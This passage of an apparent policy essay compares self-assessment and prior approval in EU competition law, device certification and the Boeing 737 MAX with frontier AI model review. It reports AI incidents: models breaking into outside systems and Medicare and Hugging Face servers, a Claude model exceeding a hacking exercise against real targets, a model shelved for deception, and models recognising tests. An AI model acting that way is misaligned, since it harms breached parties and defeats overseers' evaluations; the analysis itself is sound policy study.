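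The European Commission estimated in October 2021 that about 8% of tests had needed outside review under the old rules and that about 80% would need it under the new ones. The deadline was then seven months away, and only six notified bodies had approval to work under the new regulation. The pandemic had slowed the approval of more. The EU postponed the deadlines for existing products in 2022 and again in 2024.

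| Self-declared tests already on sale | Original deadline | After the 2022 change | After the 2024 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class D (highest risk) | May 2022 | May 2025 | December 2027 |
| Class C | May 2022 | May 2026 | December 2028 |
| Class B, and sterile products in class A | May 2022 | May 2027 | December 2029 |

Legislators let unreviewed tests stay on sale rather than take away tests that hospitals used every day. As a result, manufacturers of some of the riskiest products may rely on their own declarations for more than ten years after the EU decided that such declarations were not good enough.

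The postponement of certification covers a test only if its manufacturer does not significantly change its design or purpose. New tests have needed certification since May 2022. A manufacturer that improves an old test may therefore have to wait for certification before selling the new version, while a competitor that does not change its test can keep selling it. A licensing law for AI that exempted existing models while reviewers caught up would have the same flaw, and developers might put off safety improvements that would make a model count as new.

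### The US testing centre

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has more experience testing frontier models than any other US government body. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them of unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, so this is perhaps one and a half or two evaluations a month. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and its parent institute, NIST, promised evaluations before release in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

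The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). It has also lost staff. The government hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. In November the head of the parent institute was still filling in as director. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some people thought this might bring more money, while others feared it would politicise the findings.

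The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and in August Congress began asking why. This wastes some of the centre's capacity, because officials in California or Brussels who want the same information must run their own tests.

Outside organisations can do part of the work. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, has built a benchmark of chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). In the separate process under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) recommends bringing government-funded research centres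 into that process. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with the right skills.

By the proposal's own account, another assessor would add time and cost. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, so extra testers would speed up the process only if testing is causing the delay. If the delay comes from waiting for a senior official to read the results, more results will lengthen it.

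### How a queue grows

The five companies with testing agreements might each produce one new model or substantial update a month. If the centre had to evaluate all of them and could complete two a month, the backlog would reach 36 after a year. A model joining the queue then would wait 18 months, and its developer would probably have abandoned it by the time it was evaluated. Doubling the centre's capacity to four a month would reduce the backlog after a year to 12 models and the wait to three months.

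Even an authority that can keep up on average will have a queue, because releases come in bunches and some reviews take longer than others. In June 2026, US officials were dealing with Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 at the same time. A standard formula gives the average wait before a review begins, where *a* is the number of models arriving each month and *c* is the number the authority can complete:

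*wait in months = a / (c × (c − a))*

The formula assumes that models arrive at random, that reviews vary widely in length, and that one team reviews them one at a time. If an authority can complete five reviews a month and receives four, the average wait is 0.8 months, or about 24 days. If it receives 4.8, the average wait rises to 4.8 months. An authority that promises an answer within 30 days therefore needs staff who are sometimes idle, which finance ministries are reluctant to fund.

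Interruptions cause long delays for the same reason. If the authority that receives four models a month stops work for three months, perhaps because its director has resigned, 12 models pile up. Once work resumes, the backlog shrinks by only one model a month, so the authority needs a year to catch up.

The effect of a testing backlog depends on the law. If developers must wait for an answer, harmless models stay off the market in the meantime. If the law treats silence as approval after a fixed period, the authority approves models that nobody has tested. The US order sets a 30-day limit and does not require developers to wait, so a shortage of testers would lead to rushed tests or none.

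Exempting routine releases can shorten a queue as effectively as hiring. If four of the five monthly releases were minor updates that needed no review, a centre able to complete two evaluations a month would have only one to do. The average wait would be about two weeks, and staff would have half their time for other work. The Commission achieved something similar with block exemptions, decades before it ended notification altogether.

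### Is there an AI equivalent of the secret cartel?

The selection problem is weaker for public releases of frontier models than it was for agreements. Few companies can train such a model, and a company that wants customers has to announce it, so officials can learn of the launch from the news. If the law required every developer to submit its models, officials would receive the dangerous ones along with the harmless ones. The Commission could not expect this with agreements, because a cartel can operate for years without outsiders knowing it exists.

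Prior review of AI releases would therefore probably uncover more serious problems per file than notification did, so the Commission's wasted effort is a weaker argument against prior review. The argument is somewhat stronger if submission is voluntary, because a developer that expected a bad result could decline to take part, and the authority would again be studying the models of the most cooperative companies.

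Internal use of a model resembles a secret cartel much more than a public release does, because the authority may not know about it. A developer can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it at all. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 were in internal testing. An authority that spends all its time on release applications would have no reason to examine such a model until its developer applied to release it or something went wrong.

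Exempting minor updates could free some testers to look at internal use, but they would also need the means to find out which models a company was running, what access those models had, and what had gone wrong so far. The EU strengthened its competition inspectors' powers when it ended notification. The US centre's agreements are voluntary, so it can examine only what developers choose to show it.

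## Compliance without prior approval

Once a company no longer has to ask permission, the public relies on it to know the rule, to apply the rule honestly to its own case, and to act on the answer even when that costs money. A company can do one of these and fail at another. A small manufacturer may never have heard of Article 101. A joint venture's lawyers may know it thoroughly and still persuade themselves that a restriction is indispensable, because their client wants it. Cartel members usually know they are breaking the rule.

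### How companies adapted after 2004

The EU's evaluations mainly assessed whether companies and their lawyers could work with the new system, and they mostly could. The European Commission's 2009 report found no major difficulties with the change. By 2024 the Commission and most of those it consulted considered the rules successful, according to Gürer, Duval and Dibbits, lawyers at Linklaters, which took part in the consultation. The shortcomings they identify all concern enforcement by the authorities. Companies typically take 40 to 90 days to answer a request for information, national authorities sometimes investigate the same conduct in parallel, and the Commission cannot punish people who mislead it in an interview. These findings don't measure how often companies wrongly clear their own agreements.

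Most of the lawyers whom Steppe and colleagues interviewed welcomed the end of notification, but lawyers meet only the clients who ask for advice. In a 2015 survey for Britain's competition authority, when EU law still applied there, only 23% of businesses said they knew competition law well. Many of the rest were probably too small for their agreements to matter, but a business that doesn't know the rule cannot assess itself against it, and lawyers' accounts of how well self-assessment works will leave it out.

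Legal 500, a guide by practising lawyers, calls self-assessment "a complex exercise" even for companies that do take advice, and the Commission's past decisions offer little help. Companies may have to defend their analysis in court, which encourages care, but their lawyers also know which answer the sales director wants. Without a random sample of assessments, the evidence that companies assess themselves honestly is mostly the opinion of advisers who help them.

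### How many cartels do authorities catch?

Researchers know more about whether companies comply with the law once they understand it, because they can study cartels. Whether a fine deters a cartel depends partly on the chance of detection, which economists have tried to estimate.

In *Cartels*, Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008) used data on all the cartels the Commission had convicted since 1969. They measured how long each had lasted before detection and fitted a statistical model of how cartels form and are detected. They estimated that a cartel has a 12.9% to 13.3% chance of being detected in any given year. In 1991, Bryant and Eckard had put the American figure at 13% to 17% at most.

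Such estimates assume that every cartel runs the same risk of detection each year. If cartels last seven and a half years on average before detection, the annual risk is one divided by 7.5, or about 13%. At that rate the authorities would catch half of all cartels within five years and three quarters within ten.

But cartels that are never detected don't enter the average. Suppose 40 of 100 cartels are careless and face a 13% risk of detection each year, while the other 60 are careful enough never to be caught. A researcher studying convictions would find an annual risk of 13%, although the true average is 5.2%. The published figures therefore estimate the risk for the sort of cartel that gets caught, and are an upper limit for cartels in general. Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, used the same approach on cartels detected between 2011 and 2018, so its estimate has the same weakness.

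EU cartel fines have probably been too low to make up for the cartels that escape detection. *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe* (Monnier and Combe, 2011) estimates the companies' illicit gains in 64 Commission decisions from 1975 to 2009 and compares them with the fines. It finds the fines moderate overall, whatever probability of detection is assumed. This contradicts the defence lawyers who call EU fines draconian, though a fine can look enormous in a company's accounts and still be smaller than what the cartel earned.

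Surveys suggest that enforcement deters many cartels. Deloitte surveyed competition lawyers and companies for Britain's Office of Fair Trading in 2007. The lawyers' answers implied that each decision against a cartel had led companies to abandon or change about five others, and the companies' answers implied about 16. Both groups thought enforcement worked, but their answers differ too widely to be much use for calculating how many cartels remain.

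A fall in confessions by cartel members is just as hard to interpret. The European Economic and Social Committee noted a general decline in leniency applications, with a slight recovery more recently. Fewer companies may be forming cartels, or fewer members may be afraid of being caught. An authority that relies on confessions for most of its cartel cases couldn't tell which from its own figures.

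### What the case counts cannot show

The number of cartels an authority uncovers depends on how many exist and what share of them it finds:

*cartels uncovered = cartels in existence × share detected*

The Commission has adopted about six cartel decisions a year since 2004. This figure does not show how well firms comply, because it would be the same if 30 cartels formed each year and the authorities caught one in five, or if 120 formed and they caught one in twenty.

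A perfect count of cartels would still answer only part of the question, because abolishing notification mattered most for the debatable agreements that companies make openly and used to notify. There is no estimate of the detection rate for these agreements, and officials have limited means to investigate on their own initiative. In 2023 the Commission devoted the equivalent of 15.6 full-time staff to inspections, according to Gürer and colleagues. The existing data would look much the same whether compliance among agreements of this kind held steady, improved or got noticeably worse after 2004.

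Tax authorities can measure compliance under self-assessment through random audits. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues worked with the Danish tax authority, which audited a randomly chosen half of a sample of about 40,000 taxpayers. People evaded almost no tax on income that employers and banks had already reported, but they evaded a substantial share of the tax on income that only the taxpayer reported. The same law and penalties applied to both kinds of income, so the difference came largely from whether officials had another source of information. This suggests that self-assessment works much better when the authority does not depend on the company for the facts.

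### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The aircraft industry offers a more worrying example. Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in crashes of the aircraft. An airliner needs a certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers, so the 737 MAX did go through prior approval. But the law lets the FAA delegate parts of the work, and employees chosen and paid by Boeing examined designs and test results on the agency's behalf. By November 2016, four months before the aircraft received its certificate, the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

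The delegated work included much of the review of MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings caused it to push the nose down repeatedly, and the crews of a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight could not recover.

Boeing's engineers had assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged that the outcome would have been catastrophic. In September 2020, the House transportation committee published its findings that four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of this result. The committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role perceived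 undue pressure.

Part of that pressure was financial. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for MAX pilots, so it had a strong interest in presenting MCAS as a minor change. Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful during development, but the FAA staff deciding on training did not know. In a later settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived them. A panel of aviation regulators from several countries concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work was adequate.

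Boeing knew the rule but failed to assess the design honestly and to pass on what it found. The threat of liability did not prevent these failures, although the crashes eventually cost the company around $20 billion. A company that has convinced itself a failure is very unlikely will not spend much to avoid it, however large the potential loss.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who represent it, protected their right to speak to the agency directly, and created penalties for managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including changes to systems that can act without a pilot's command. A company's engineers can still do most of the calculations, but the FAA may not delegate certain decisions about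 critical design features until its own staff have checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave, since a whole safety case may depend on them.

The FAA's judgement was not obviously better than Boeing's. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency told airlines to remind pilots of the emergency procedure, let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and grounded it only after the second crash. The case is strong evidence against letting a company control what its regulator knows, but weaker evidence that officials would have stopped the MAX if they had done all the work themselves.

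### How developers' assessments have held up

AI developers have a shorter record, but outsiders have begun to see some of the reasoning behind their decisions. In August 2026, Anthropic argued at length in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models posed little risk of catastrophe. One part dealt with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic based its conclusion on eight claims, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe, undetected misalignment across all situations was very unlikely. It also listed several ways it could be wrong, including that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

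The evaluation group METR reviewed that part of the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

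Anthropic's answer was probably right, but its method could have produced the same answer even if the risk had been higher. That matters for any regime built on self-assessment, because the models were fairly safe in July due to their limited capabilities, and those limits will not last. The review was also light. It was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it, though Anthropic removed nothing and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions.

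METR had found similar problems earlier in the year. In March, METR (2026) was concerned that Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 was weaker because models noticed they were being tested. In a May review, METR said it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its claim that the risk from models automating research was "very low".

By November METR had far more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it again accepted that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the July models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move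 faster.

A company can assess itself honestly but understate its uncertainty when it reports the result publicly. Anthropic's public report stated that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Nothing in the public version was false, but a regulator who read only that version would have thought the speedup was further below two.

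Anthropic has also reported embarrassing failures. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights the company's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to catch dangerous chemical and biological requests. The company had not noticed the gap at the time, so its earlier assessment relied on protection that was partly missing. Inspectors reading that assessment when it came out would have had no reason to doubt it either, unless they had tested the classifier.

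### Acting on a bad result

The clearest case of a developer acting against its immediate interests is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's own standards for alignment. The Wall Street Journal described more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. No law required OpenAI to wait, and a company that ignored its own tests would have launched in October. The delay may have been short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

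*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety. Calvin objected that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable, and had written a weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on models it uses internally. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He also listed choices by Anthropic that he considers commercially costly and good for safety, such as strict biological safeguards and the delay of Mythos.

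Flexibility makes compliance hard to judge, though it is reasonable to want when the technology changes every few months. A manufacturer that fails the third condition of Article 101(3) cannot rewrite the condition, whereas California lets developers set and revise their own risk limits. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the company had left out safeguards its own framework required and had therefore broken the state's new law. OpenAI replied that the wording of the framework, which it had written itself, was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods.

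There is too little public record of enforcement under the act to settle such arguments. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting California's law into practice, describes an approach where the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives officials the means to verify the companies' claims. It predicts that California will need better evaluators and fuller reports of serious incidents. A year without penalties could mean that developers are complying, or that officials are still learning how to check compliance.

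Late reporting is a more concrete problem. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". Either OpenAI knew in June and waited months to tell the government, or it did not know because its monitoring had missed the intrusion. A fine for late reporting would help prevent such delays but do little about missed intrusions.

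### When the developer does not know

Companies that sign an agreement can read it, so the two chemical companies know what they have promised each other, even if they are unsure how a court would weigh their new plant's benefits or how the market will develop. Even when a board has never suspected a cartel, the salespeople who fixed the prices know what they did. But with an AI model, it is possible that nobody in the company knows what the model can do or has already done.

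A company's review of its own systems can miss incidents, as Anthropic's did in 2026. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three cases in which its models had gained access to real outside systems. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of records. The company came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million records. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, a Claude model reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious.

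Anthropic had no obvious reason to hide the fourth incident after publishing three, so the omission looks like an honest mistake. The incident took seven months to find, and preparation for an outside review brought it to light. According to Calvin, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, but later retreated from this view. In its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

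Tests before release can miss dangerous behaviour simply because it is rare. Suppose a model does something harmful once in every 10,000 tasks. The chance that 1,000 tests reveal nothing is

*(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 90%*

If a model does something harmful in about one of every 10,000 tasks, and customers give it a million tasks a day, it will do the harmful thing about 100 times a day. More tests would help detect this, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

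That is a large assumption, since some models can detect when they are being tested. Behaviour can also vary with a model's tools and instructions, and developers cannot try every combination. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access switched on and the usual safeguards switched off. In nine of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, about one in five, an ordinary test would have revealed the behaviour within a few runs if it had reproduced those conditions.

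The institute later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although it often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A developer that relied on those answers would have cleared the model. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

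Developers also lack the kind of settled professional standard that accountants and aircraft engineers can fall back on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier models. Most existing AI standards predate these models and deal with systems built for one purpose. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, and most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so a developer could follow good current practice and still overlook a serious danger.

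Higher penalties are most effective at improving the parts of compliance that a company controls. They give it reason to learn the rule, stop slanting its conclusions, and hold back a model that fails. They can also lead it to search further, as Anthropic's second look through its records shows. But a developer that has run every test it knows of and reported the results candidly may still be wrong about its model, and a larger fine would not help it identify the missing test.

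## Legal certainty

A developer could know everything about its model and still not know whether releasing it is lawful. Many companies assume that only an official approval can settle that question, and that self-assessment leaves them guessing. How much any answer is worth depends on four things:

1. The company can find out beforehand what test it has to meet.
2. It gets an answer before it has to commit its money.
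3. The answer binds the authority that gave it, as well as other authorities and the courts.
4. The answer holds for as long as the company needs it.

The EU's merger rules come close to providing all four. The Commission has published guidelines on how it judges mergers. It must decide by a fixed deadline, and the merger counts as cleared if it does not. National authorities may not then block the merger under their own competition law. The Commission can revoke a clearance only on narrow grounds, for instance if the companies gave it false information or broke a condition. Companies that notified an agreement under Regulation 17 rarely got as much legal certainty.

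### What a comfort letter was worth

A formal exemption bound national courts while it was in force, but very few agreements had one. The European Commission wrote in 2009 that many of the others had remained in "legal limbo".

The usual substitute for a formal decision was a comfort letter from the European Commission. In July 1980 the Court of Justice held that these letters were neither exemptions nor negative clearances. National courts could treat them as one fact among others but did not have to follow them, as the Commission acknowledged in its 1999 white paper.

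A comfort letter could even cause problems in court. Suppose officials had written to the two chemical companies that their shared plant restricted competition but deserved an exemption. If the German partner later withdrew and the French one sued, the judge would have an official opinion that the prohibition applied, but no power to grant the exemption. The judge could wait for a formal Commission decision, but officials had sent the letter to avoid making one.

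The letters also did not fully bind the Commission. In 1985 it sent one to Schöller, a German ice cream maker, about contracts that required shops to buy ice cream only from Schöller. Six years later Mars complained that it could not get its ice cream bars into enough German shops. The Commission reopened the case and prohibited the contracts, and in 1995 the EU's lower court accepted that the market had changed enough to justify this.

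Companies seem to have tolerated these weaknesses. The Commission reported in 1999 that comfort letters had worked very well and won general acceptance. The Commission was describing its own practice, but the claim is plausible because most agreements never reach a court and notification already protected companies from fines.

### What replaced approval

The 2004 reform ended the official reply but helped companies that had read the law correctly. Suppose the chemical companies' lawyers think that the agreement restricts competition but has a 90% chance of meeting all four conditions for an exception. Since 2004, the companies have had roughly the same chance of enforcing it in court. Before 2004, they would have needed a formal exemption, which they would probably never have received.

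The Commission relied on general guidance, which it had been publishing in some form since 1962, to help companies judge their own agreements. In 2004 it added guidelines on how to apply the four conditions. Any company can use these guidelines, whereas a comfort letter helped only the companies that received it, and a company that finds a clear answer in them does not have to wait for one. But the guidelines do not bind national courts, and nobody has applied them to the company's own facts.

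In 2004 the Commission published a notice offering informal guidance letters on questions that existing law and guidance did not answer. Very few companies asked for one in the first five years. The Commission thought none of the requests came close to qualifying, because a letter would in effect have been one of the old comfort letters. Steinvorth (2022), in *European Commission Changes its Policy on Providing Guidance*, adds that the conditions were stringent and that the Commission interpreted them strictly.

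Article 10 of Regulation 1/2003 also allows the Commission to decide on its own initiative, where the public interest requires it, that the prohibition does not apply to an agreement. National courts and authorities could not contradict such a decision, so it would offer the protection that comfort letters lacked. National authorities can decide only that they see no grounds for action, and that decision does not bind other authorities or courts.

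By the time of the 2024 evaluation, the Commission had never used Article 10. Steppe and colleagues asked lawyers whether it could be useful, and 71% of the 191 who answered thought so. Some contrasted it with "guidance by fining", where companies learn from others' penalties what is forbidden but not what is allowed. Two doubted that the Commission should take on the extra work. Their concern is reasonable, since a few favourable decisions would encourage other companies to lobby for their own, and the old queue could form again.

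### When legal advice turns out to be wrong

A company that cannot get an official answer can pay a lawyer for advice. In June 2013, the Court of Justice ruled on how much protection such advice gives, in a case about Schenker and other freight forwarders in Austria. The forwarders had agreed on prices for shipments that combined several customers' goods. An Austrian court had accepted their arrangement in 1996 as a minor cartel under Austrian law, and a law firm later advised them that it was permissible.

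The Court of Justice held that neither the lawyers' advice nor the national ruling protected the forwarders from a fine under EU law. A company that must have known it was restricting competition cannot escape a fine by showing that it misunderstood the law. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general in the case, had advised the court to excuse a company that gave an independent specialist all the facts and relied in good faith on advice that was not obviously wrong.

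The court's rule prevents companies from shopping for a favorable legal opinion. It was easy to apply to the forwarders, who had fixed prices. It is harsher on a company that paid for careful advice on a debatable agreement and followed it. An AI developer that hires an outside evaluator would be in a similar position unless the evaluator's conclusion had some legal effect.

In 2009 the Commission said that it imposed more than symbolic fines only where published rules or earlier cases had established that the conduct was unlawful. It concluded that companies facing genuine legal uncertainty ran no risk of a fine.

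A company assessing its own conduct cannot be sure that officials will see a new kind of case as uncertain. In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, with no price fixing, and the Commission reduced the fines by 20% for that reason. Officials presumably still thought the conduct was plainly unlawful.

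### Does uncertainty discourage useful cooperation?

Some companies and lawyers told the Commission during its 2009 review that uncertainty had stopped investments that would have gone ahead with the protection of notification. Others said that companies would restructure deals to bring them under the merger rules, even though this made the deals less efficient. If so, those companies valued a binding answer more than the efficiency they lost. The Commission replied that nobody had supplied a concrete example of a problem, and that most respondents preferred the new system. The lack of examples is weak evidence that there was no problem, because a company that drops a plan on its lawyers' advice has little reason to publicise it.

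Agreements on sustainability are now the main test of this complaint. Suppose all the makers of a household cleaner want to stop selling their cheapest and most polluting version. A company that did this alone would lose customers to the others, so they agree to do it together. Their agreement restricts competition because it removes a cheap product from the shops. It may still be lawful if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, but much of the benefit goes to people who live near polluted rivers and may never buy the product. Lawyers disagree about how far the benefit to those people counts.

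Under the notification system, washing machine manufacturers obtained a formal exemption for an agreement to stop making their least efficient machines. The Commission accepted that buyers would save on electricity and that the environment would benefit. Companies can still use that reasoning, but they can no longer apply for a formal exemption.

Among the lawyers who thought Article 10 could be useful, about one in ten said it could help with new issues such as sustainability, and that the lack of guidance might deter valuable projects. In answer to another question, six said the lack of case law in areas like sustainability made self-assessment complex and risky. These are small numbers in a study of 226 people, but the questions were broad and the lawyers raised the issue themselves, so others may have agreed without mentioning it. The study did not count abandoned projects.

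A Dutch case suggests that blocking such an agreement does not always prevent the benefit. In 2013, supermarkets, farmers and poultry processors planned to sell only chicken raised to higher welfare standards. The Dutch competition authority surveyed consumers and found that they would pay about 82 cents more per kilogram for the improvements, which would cost them €1.46 per kilogram. It concluded that the plan restricted competition without enough benefit to buyers. When it looked again in 2020, supermarkets had separately raised their chicken standards above those in the abandoned plan. But shoppers can see a welfare label and choose to pay for it, which gives each supermarket a reason to act alone. Supermarkets have less reason to act alone on pollution that shoppers cannot see on the shelf.

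### The return of individual guidance

The Commission began to soften its position during the pandemic. In April 2020 it sent a comfort letter to Medicines for Europe, an association of generic drug manufacturers whose members wanted to coordinate production of hospital medicines that were running short. Steinvorth thinks the Commission learned from the experience that businesses needed guidance in more situations than it had expected.

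The European Commission's *Commission Notice on informal guidance relating to novel or unresolved questions* (2022) now sets the terms. A company has to show only that existing law and guidance are not clear enough on its question, whereas before it had to show that the question was wholly unanswered. Officials also consider whether a letter would add to legal certainty, based on factors such as the size of the investment, how common the practice is, and whether the agreement serves the EU's priorities, a factor that favours green projects.

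A guidance letter gives a company weak protection. The Commission can refuse to issue one, and it promises only to do its best to tell the company within a reasonable time what it intends to do. The letter does not bind national authorities or courts, and the Commission can change or revoke it. In principle, the Commission will not fine a company for relying on the letter in good faith, provided the company described the facts accurately.

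Asking for a letter is also risky because the Commission may keep the information a company supplies and use it to open an investigation, even if the company withdraws its request. Notification, by contrast, had protected companies from fines.

The European Commission issued its first two guidance letters under the new notice on 9 July 2025, nearly three years after the notice took effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *First Informal Guidance Letters on Sustainability-Related Agreements* (2025). One went to APM Terminals, a port operator in the Maersk group that wanted to buy battery-powered container equipment jointly with other operators. According to Crowell & Moring's *The European Commission issues competition guidance in the transport sector*, the operators must remain free to buy separately, their joint purchases are capped in volume, and they may share only the sensitive information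 they strictly need. The guidance is valid for five years, and other operators can read it and copy the safeguards.

The other letter went to BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Thyssenkrupp, which planned to negotiate together for licences to mobile communications patents. The three carmakers belonged to corporate groups that took part in the diesel exhaust cartel, which may help explain why they wanted an answer before going ahead. Germany's competition authority had already said in June 2024 that it would tolerate the negotiating group, according to Noerr's *Update on licensing negotiation groups* (2025), but the companies waited another 13 months for the Commission's view. Arnold & Porter present both letters as concerning sustainability, though the link is much weaker for mobile communications patents in cars than for electric port equipment, where it is obvious.

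Other responses reach more companies. In 2023 the Commission added a chapter on sustainability agreements to its general guidelines. Britain's competition authority published its own guidance that year and invited companies to discuss their plans. It said it would not fine companies that discussed their plans openly and addressed its concerns.

### The unpublished US criteria

In competition law the criteria are public and companies mostly argue about how they apply, whereas American AI developers have had to work without knowing the criteria. Axios' *AI+ Government* (June 2026) described a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies, with few published standards, where developers had to deal with "personalities and broader politics as much as policy".

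Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, went further that month in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He argued that nobody, including the officials making the decisions, knew what a developer had to do to get a model released. The officials had no standard that would assure them a model was safe, so he expected them to refuse every request for a general release until they had one. Ball had an interest in the outcome, as he disclosed an upcoming job at OpenAI, which had just limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request.

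The prediction was too pessimistic. OpenAI got approval on 8 July, more than three weeks before officials finished their framework. But the approval supports Ball's complaint about the criteria, because no other developer could learn from the public record why officials had changed their minds.

Completing the framework did not resolve the uncertainty, because the White House kept it secret. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Stan (2026) reported in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that they argued secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. The White House had mostly left smaller developers and those that publish their weights out of its previews, so these developers have to rely on anonymous sources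 to learn that they are probably exempt.

There is a good case for keeping part of the framework secret. A serious test of hacking ability may use software flaws that nobody has fixed, or methods known only to intelligence agencies, and publishing the test would reveal these to attackers. A developer that wanted to avoid review could also train its model to do badly on published questions. And hostile governments would learn from a precise threshold what level of ability American officials consider dangerous.

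These reasons apply to the test questions and perhaps to the exact scores, but they do not explain why developers cannot know how long a review may last, who decides, what the outcomes can be, or how to challenge a decision. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts classified testing but asks for all of this information. De Mooy also wants officials to publish the kinds of ability that trigger a review, and to let a model go ahead when the review period ends unless they can cite a specific legal power to stop it.

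De Mooy cites American export control as a precedent. For decades the government has published technical thresholds, such as encryption key length, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The comparison works less well for AI because a company can measure its own encryption key but cannot run a classified test on its own model. De Mooy suggests a public threshold for computing power or capability as a first screen, but admits that computing power is a poor measure of danger because developers can make a model more capable after training with little extra computation. Even with a crude screen, most small developers would know that they need not worry.

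### Broad standards in California and the EU

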